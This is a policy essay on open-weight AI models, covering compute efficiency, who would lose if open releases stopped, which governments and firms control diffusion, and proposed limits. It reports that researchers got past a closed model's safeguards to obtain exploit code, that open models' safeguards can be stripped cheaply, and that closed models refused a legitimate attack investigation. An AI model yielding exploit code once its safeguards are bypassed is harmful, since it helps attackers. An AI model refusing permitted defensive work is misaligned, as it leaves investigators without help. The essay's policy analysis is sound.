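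Better algorithms may also help large developers more than small ones. The newsletter describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about a sixth of the compute for the same result at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and about a twenty-sixth at 30 times that scale. The experiments were tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for models the size of V4-Pro.

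### Why don't cheaper models close the gap?

Cheaper training also helps the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes an *access effect*, where more people can afford to reach a given level of capability, from a *performance effect*, where everyone can get a better model for the same money. A follower can therefore reach the leader's old level while the leader moves further ahead.

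By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, a leader that spends 100 times as much as a follower is about 18 ECI points ahead. If training methods and hardware improve at the central rates above, both gain about 8 points a year without spending more. The follower then reaches the leader's current score in a little over two years, but the leader is still about 18 points ahead.

In practice, the leader also spends more each year. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates of $4.6 million for training GPT-3 in 2020 and up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. The assumed 15 points a year includes this growth in spending, so a follower with a fixed budget would fall about 7 points further behind each year. To keep up, it would have to increase its budget roughly sixfold each year.

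The leading AI companies keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but published almost nothing about GPT-4's. Developers such as DeepSeek still publish detailed papers alongside their weights. If they stopped releasing both the papers and the weights, training costs would probably fall more slowly for everyone outside the leading companies.

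Open weights let followers avoid this race. Without them, followers catch up only where extra capability stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A better model adds almost nothing there, so as training gets cheaper, everyone can eventually have an equally useful one.

### Firms that can switch to an API

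A firm that can send its data to OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't have to lose any capability and might gain some, but it would pay more and have less control over the model.

The provider's models could also become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. R Street, a think tank, opposes restrictions on open models, so it has a reason to stress the episode. Still, the outage shows a risk that no contract with Anthropic would have removed.

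A firm could keep an old open model as a backup for such cases. In the worst case above, the backup would be 20 points worse than the firm's usual model after a year, which might be fine for summarising support calls but not for writing software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues also warn in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that many products can fail together if they depend on the same model. Such failures would become more likely if a stop pushed most firms onto two or three APIs.

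### Firms and governments that can't send data out

Confidentiality or regulation may require hospitals, banks and defence ministries to keep their data on their own machines. In the model, they would face the full setback unless a closed developer agreed to install its AI on their premises. A large bank or a friendly government might get such a deal, but a small hospital probably wouldn't.

The damage would depend on the task. A hospital that uses a model to turn doctors' notes into a standard form may already be close to the point where a better model makes little difference. Pilz and colleagues contrast such uses with zero-sum ones, such as trading and law, where the value comes from doing better than an opponent. A law firm that must keep its documents in-house would be at a disadvantage against one that could use the latest closed model, even if its own model worked as well as before.

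Governments face the same problem in cyber defence and intelligence. A state outside the United States and China may also be unwilling to depend on an API that either government could switch off. Such a state would have the strongest reason to pay for its own pretraining, even if its model were worse than the best open model already released for the first year or two.

### Academic researchers

Researchers would lose less than firms on many questions because they often need a model's weights but not the best model, as was the case in 2022. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers also need models that stay available, since other people can't repeat an experiment on a closed model after its developer retires it. Old open weights would still meet both needs.

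They would also keep models without safety filters. Kapoor and colleagues mention a study that used such models to simulate people's behavior online, including abuse. Most closed models would have refused to produce some of the text.

The setback would affect people who study what the newest models can do. If a new kind of behaviour appeared only in models 15 points better than the best open one, outsiders could observe it through an API but couldn't look for its cause inside the model. Few universities could train a comparable model. Some work, such as tracing a bias back to training data, is already impossible with most open models because the data is unpublished.

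### People who use home hardware

Home users already run models much weaker than the best open ones. Epoch AI found that models for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. That puts home users up to 15 points behind the closed frontier, while the best open model is 5 points behind. If large releases stopped but Alibaba and Google kept publishing small models, home users might not notice for months.

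If small releases stopped too, home users would still have about 10 points to gain from large models that are already public but don't fit on their machines. Cheaper hardware would help slowly. If memory got cheaper at the same 1.3-fold annual rate as computing, the 21 gaming cards needed to hold a heavily compressed trillion-parameter model would take about 12 years to cost as little as one does today.

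Home users would progress faster if volunteers or small companies distilled the large models into small ones. In the model, catching up with the best old open model would give home users eight months' worth of progress. After that, they would be stuck unless someone also improved the large models.

### People who want the safeguards removed

Some people have good reasons to retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work because it involved analyzing an attack. It then used a compressed version of Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, according to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*. If major open-weight releases stopped, investigators could keep using GLM-5.2, but they might be examining attacks by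 much better models.

Criminals can use the same weights, so a stop could also prevent harm. Kapoor and colleagues focus on *marginal risk*, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with other tools. They set out six steps for estimating it, and in 2024 found that six of the seven misuse studies they checked against these steps were incomplete. In their own analysis, they found little added risk from open models that search for software flaws, but considerable risk from image models that make sexual pictures of real people without consent.

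The evidence on software has changed since 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case where malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Judging the effect of a stop in releases requires using the six steps to compare the *next* open model with everything already available, including GLM-5.3. The table shows the steps applied to this type of attack.

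| Step | Attacks built from published fixes |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals read a fix and attack people who haven't received it yet |
| Existing risk | GLM-5.3 can already build such attacks, and anyone can keep a copy |
| Existing defences | Software makers send out updates, and users install them |
| Evidence of added risk | A better model might do it more cheaply or attack harder targets, but nobody has measured by how much |
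| Ease of defence | Software makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and sending it out |
| Uncertainty | Some attackers might get the same help from a closed model |

A stop would therefore do little about attacks that GLM-5.3 can already carry out. It would do even less about sexual images, since many of the models used to make them run on an ordinary phone or laptop. Its main benefit would be to withhold abilities that no open model has yet, which may include the ability to carry out the attacks on Chrome that Kimi K3 couldn't. If no other releaser published a model with such abilities, criminals might go longer without them.

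The extra time could help defenders. Pilz and colleagues argue that the companies with the best models can use their lead to find and fix weaknesses before others can exploit them. In the model, open weights normally reach today's closed level after four months. If the substitute were four months further behind, defenders would have eight months. The added time might help less in fields such as biology, where Pilz and colleagues expect that even a much better model may not produce a defence.

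Even if releases stopped completely, criminals could eventually reach the level of today's closed models by further training the open models already released. A gain of 5 points on the ECI would be enough. Hacking skills may improve faster or slower than the general score, but Z.ai and Anysphere have both shown that coding ability responds well to further training.

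## Who controls how far capability spreads?

No single company or government can end the supply of strong open models today, because any one developer close to the frontier could keep it going by continuing to publish. But users are less protected than they seem, since one government has authority over most of the leading developers that release these models. Governments can also forbid people to use a model that anyone can download.

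### How strong is the asymmetry?

If Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Amazon and Nvidia each had a 30% chance of stopping open releases next year, and each decided independently, the chance that all five would stop is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. The 30% is illustrative, but any moderate figure gives a small result.

However, three of the five are Chinese, and their government could stop them together. If those three always acted as one, only three independent decisions would be left, and the chance of a complete stop would rise about elevenfold to 2.7% (0.3³), which is still small.

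The same arithmetic makes it hard to keep a dangerous model unpublished. If ten developers each train such a model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

One remaining releaser might also not be enough. If only Amazon still published strong open-weight models, it could refuse under Ergo's licence to let its cloud rivals sell access. A trailing actor without data-centre chips would then have to rent the model from Amazon, much like using a closed model through an API. Amazon could also attach stricter terms to the next version, and its users would have no other strong open-weight model to switch to.

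A lone releaser could exclude whole regions too. Meta's licence for Llama 4 gave no rights to companies and individuals based in the European Union. Europeans could use Mistral or Qwen instead, but they would have had no open-weight alternative if Meta had been the only releaser.

### Who can stop what?

| Who | Can stop | Cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Their own next release | Use of models they have already published |
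| Chinese government | New releases by most leading open developers | Foreign use of weights already online |
| US government | American releases, and lawful use of Chinese models in the US | Chinese releases, or downloads elsewhere |
| European Union | Lawful supply of a model in Europe | Releases elsewhere |
| Hosting sites | Downloads from their own pages | Copies on other sites and private machines |
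| Cloud providers | Use of a model on their machines | Use by people with their own hardware |
| Chip suppliers | Training of larger models | Use of existing models on existing chips |
| Closed-model companies | Anyone's access to their own models | Anyone else's release |

### Company leaders and the Chinese government

Meta and Alibaba have kept their best models closed once they had something to sell. Decisions like these can depend on very few people. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over reports of affairs, one with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that President Trump and Vice-President Vance had intervened, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models.

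China's government could delay or refuse the strongest releases under its draft export licence, but its officials seem to want different things. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Xi Jinping has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems. China's standards body is drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which could help spread Chinese models and might later help restrict access to them.

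The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China believe China plans to make other countries dependent on its AI. They cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". If that is the plan, China has a reason to keep releasing open-weight models until users can't easily switch. So far, many users seem able to. OpenRouter's customers dropped Llama within months, and DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

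### What the United States has done about Chinese models

The US government has restricted its own use of Chinese models but has not banned private companies from using them. On 24 July the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on DeepSeek's models. The department made the order public only in October, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. The order doesn't cover the Department of Defense or the intelligence agencies.

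Several of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which stores users' data in China. An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own servers would avoid that problem. The department also warned that the models could produce biased or harmful content, which could happen wherever they run.

*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that in July officials were also considering procurement limits and security warnings to discourage companies from using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had earlier considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American trade with the organisations it names. Listing alone might not achieve much, since Hugging Face was still able to use GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, which is already on the list.

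The prospect of restrictions alarmed start-ups. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, which has nearly 200 member companies, asked the administration not to cut off access to foreign open models. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) describes the letter's main arguments:

- Cutting off access would raise American companies' costs while their foreign competitors kept using the models.
- Agencies could set stricter rules for government systems and critical infrastructure, but running or fine-tuning public weights in the United States shouldn't trigger those rules by itself.
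- Copying weights across borders costs almost nothing, so the government should concentrate on rules it can enforce.

The association also cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding start-ups linked to the investor Y Combinator ran most of their live operations on open-weight models. Nobody has independently checked that figure. One member, Suhail Doshi, said a ban would immediately shut down "hundreds of companies", according to Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban*. He probably exaggerated, since many companies could switch to American open models or closed ones. Still, a sudden ban would hurt them much more than a halt to new releases.

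Politico's sources said at the time that senior officials had not seriously considered an outright ban. There was still no general ban in mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). On 24 November a White House official said the administration's policy was "strong support" for open-weight models, though The Straits Times reported that tougher action against Chinese ones was still under consideration.

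Congress may go further than the White House:

- **The China FIREWALL Act**, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them.
- **Section 1651** of the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Department of Defense from buying or using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also covers models "substantially derived" from theirs, for example by fine-tuning or distillation.
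- **Another bill**, which advanced in Congress by September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The defence bill's wording could affect many non-Chinese models. Anysphere's Composer 2 would almost certainly count as derived from Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a harder case, because the start of its post-training used some examples generated by Kimi. Lawyers would have to decide how much of this data makes a model "substantially derived".

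The two House committees added 12 recommendations in November. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them.

The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. The two are similar in that their use can be hidden, since a renamed derivative of a Chinese model is hard to trace. But replacing a model doesn't require removing physical equipment, and even in DoorDash's hardest case the replacement would take up to six months.

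The committees also propose a national open-weight initiative. The government would provide computing power and shared testing facilities, and federal agencies would be early customers. Developers would get "lawful access to American frontier models for training", which Uren thinks might allow legal distillation from closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably oppose this, since both now forbid such distillation.

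None of these proposals had become law by early December. The Republican chairmen behind the House report will lose their majority in January because Democrats won both chambers in November's elections.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates developers more than it regulates downloads of their models. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft licence. The developer of such a model must test it, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork only if they fall below the EU threshold.

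DeepSeek's V4-Pro is probably just under the limit and Inkling just over it, though the estimates of their training compute are too rough to confirm this. The next generation of leading open models will probably be clearly above the limit.

A custom licence can also disqualify a model from the open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses or restricts use by companies with more than a set number of users. The licences for Ergo, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open therefore probably wouldn't qualify.

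The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue and require them to withdraw a model from the European market. Withdrawal would end official support and deter cautious companies from using the model, but it couldn't erase copies that others had already downloaded. A foreign developer with little business in Europe might prefer to exclude Europeans in its licence, as Meta did with Llama 4. The EU can therefore limit which models Europeans may lawfully use more easily than it can stop capability from spreading.

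### Hosting sites and cloud providers

Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people can upload copies elsewhere. Alibaba's ModelScope already hosts many Chinese models for download. Losing Hugging Face would mostly hurt people who need smaller or less popular models, which fewer sites copy.

Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face. It has little commercial reason to close the site, because almost every model on it can run on Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face was already an American company, so the purchase changes little about which government can give it orders. A more realistic worry is that Nvidia would favour its own models in search results or make rival chips less convenient to use.

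The purchase matters more because Nvidia also supports several other developers of open models. It has put about $800 million into Reflection, and Zhou reports that Nvidia was considering anything from buying a larger stake to hiring the start-up's core team. If it hired the team, there could be one fewer independent American developer releasing open models. A government that wanted to discourage open models could affect several developers at once by pressuring Nvidia.

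Cloud providers matter most to users who can't afford the hardware for a trillion-parameter model. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks can all offer open Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute, so if one host refused a model, customers could move to another host. If the US government told all American hosts to drop a model, many small companies could no longer use it, even though they could still download it.

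### Chip suppliers

Chip controls mainly affect future models. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its control over chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This unit combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. The rule can also cover chips that a data centre has already installed, if it later starts renting them out this way.

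Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. With that many chips, DeepSeek would have needed about five months to train V3, and a model needing as much compute as V4-Pro would take about 15 months. A Chinese developer could still rent enough chips for post-training, but it would have trouble pretraining a leading model on rented chips without a licensed data centre.

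The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously told companies that its rules did not cover renting out computing power and had supported a bill to extend its authority.

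Congress is close to adding three more controls. The Chip Security Act would target smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would make American allies stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed agreed to include them in the final defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

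Chip export controls would lead Chinese developers to train weaker models or release them later. But a shortage of chips is also one of their reasons for releasing models openly, so the best Chinese models would most likely improve more slowly but stay open for longer.

### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

If strong open releases stopped, more people would depend on closed models, which others can switch off. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

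When the government learned of their report, it ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to the company statement quoted by Willison (2026), the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off, including Americans.

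The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often, which made Fable slightly less useful to customers.

Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the report was minor, and outsiders can't check the comparison without the prompts. But if Anthropic is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, and all other users lost access to the model.

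Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, but a broader order could have covered that model too. A developer can also cut off customers for its own reasons, and American companies already refuse to sell to some countries. Someone who holds an open model's weights can't be cut off in either way, though their own government could forbid them to use it.

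### Should governments limit open releases?

The best argument for a limit is that nobody can take back a dangerous model after publication. The House committees report that, in September, an American developer found Z.ai's newest open model about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say users can strip the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also worries that sufficiently capable open models could help people make biological weapons from public information.

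A limit on open-weight releases would have to bind nearly every capable developer, because one release is enough to spread the capability. If only the United States imposed a limit, Chinese developers would supply the models instead. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Palantir and others warned against "premature restrictions" for this reason (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The warning also suits their businesses, but they are right that a limit without China's cooperation would accomplish little. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would be much more effective, since together they have authority over most developers who can train such models.

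The opposite approach is to **pay for more American releases**. Lambert's ATOM Project, a campaign begun in 2025, calls for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips devoted to open models. Supporters say trailing actors would then have a supplier that didn't depend on China or on one company's changing strategy. But Reflection used about that many chips to train Beam, which still trailed the newest Chinese models, so hardware on that scale may be necessary but isn't enough to match them. Public funding can also end after an election.

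The Manhattan Institute would instead give closed developers a reason to publish open models. These developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the institute's proposal, a company that used this protection would have to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent testers had checked them. Trailing actors could then plan around future releases, and the government wouldn't have to pay for training.

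The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and different enough from the company's best product to protect its secrets. The institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. A company could also decide that antitrust protection wasn't worth publishing such models. If the requirement were vague, a company could satisfy it by publishing models well below its best, which Google and OpenAI already do.

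**Release after testing** is a compromise that Thinking Machines supported in July 2026. The strongest version would require developers to test what a determined attacker could turn the model into, as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. Most models would pass, so trailing actors would lose little. The US government's voluntary tests don't do this. Its August framework left out American open-weight models, though it could add them if their abilities jumped, according to Xinhua.

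Testing is limited because others can improve the model afterwards, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, using far more computing power than a tester normally would. A model that was safe on its release date could become dangerous a year later through methods nobody had tried. Testers could add a safety margin, but a large one would block many useful models.

The start-ups prefer to **leave releases unrestricted**. They argued in their letter that American developers should be able to publish unless the government shows that a release creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards wouldn't be enough. Huang adds that openness lets outsiders find flaws and build defences, and that a world relying on a single model would be "extremely fragile", as 凤凰网 quotes him in Chinese. The Fable suspension is good evidence for his point about relying on a single model.

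This approach puts the burden of proof on the government when it has the least evidence. The clearest proof that a model is dangerous would be a serious attack, and by then the weights would have spread widely. The committees point to South Korea, where an attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model to break into several large banks in September and October. Regulators could fix this by accepting worrying test results as proof of material risk, but then the start-ups' rule would be much like release after testing.
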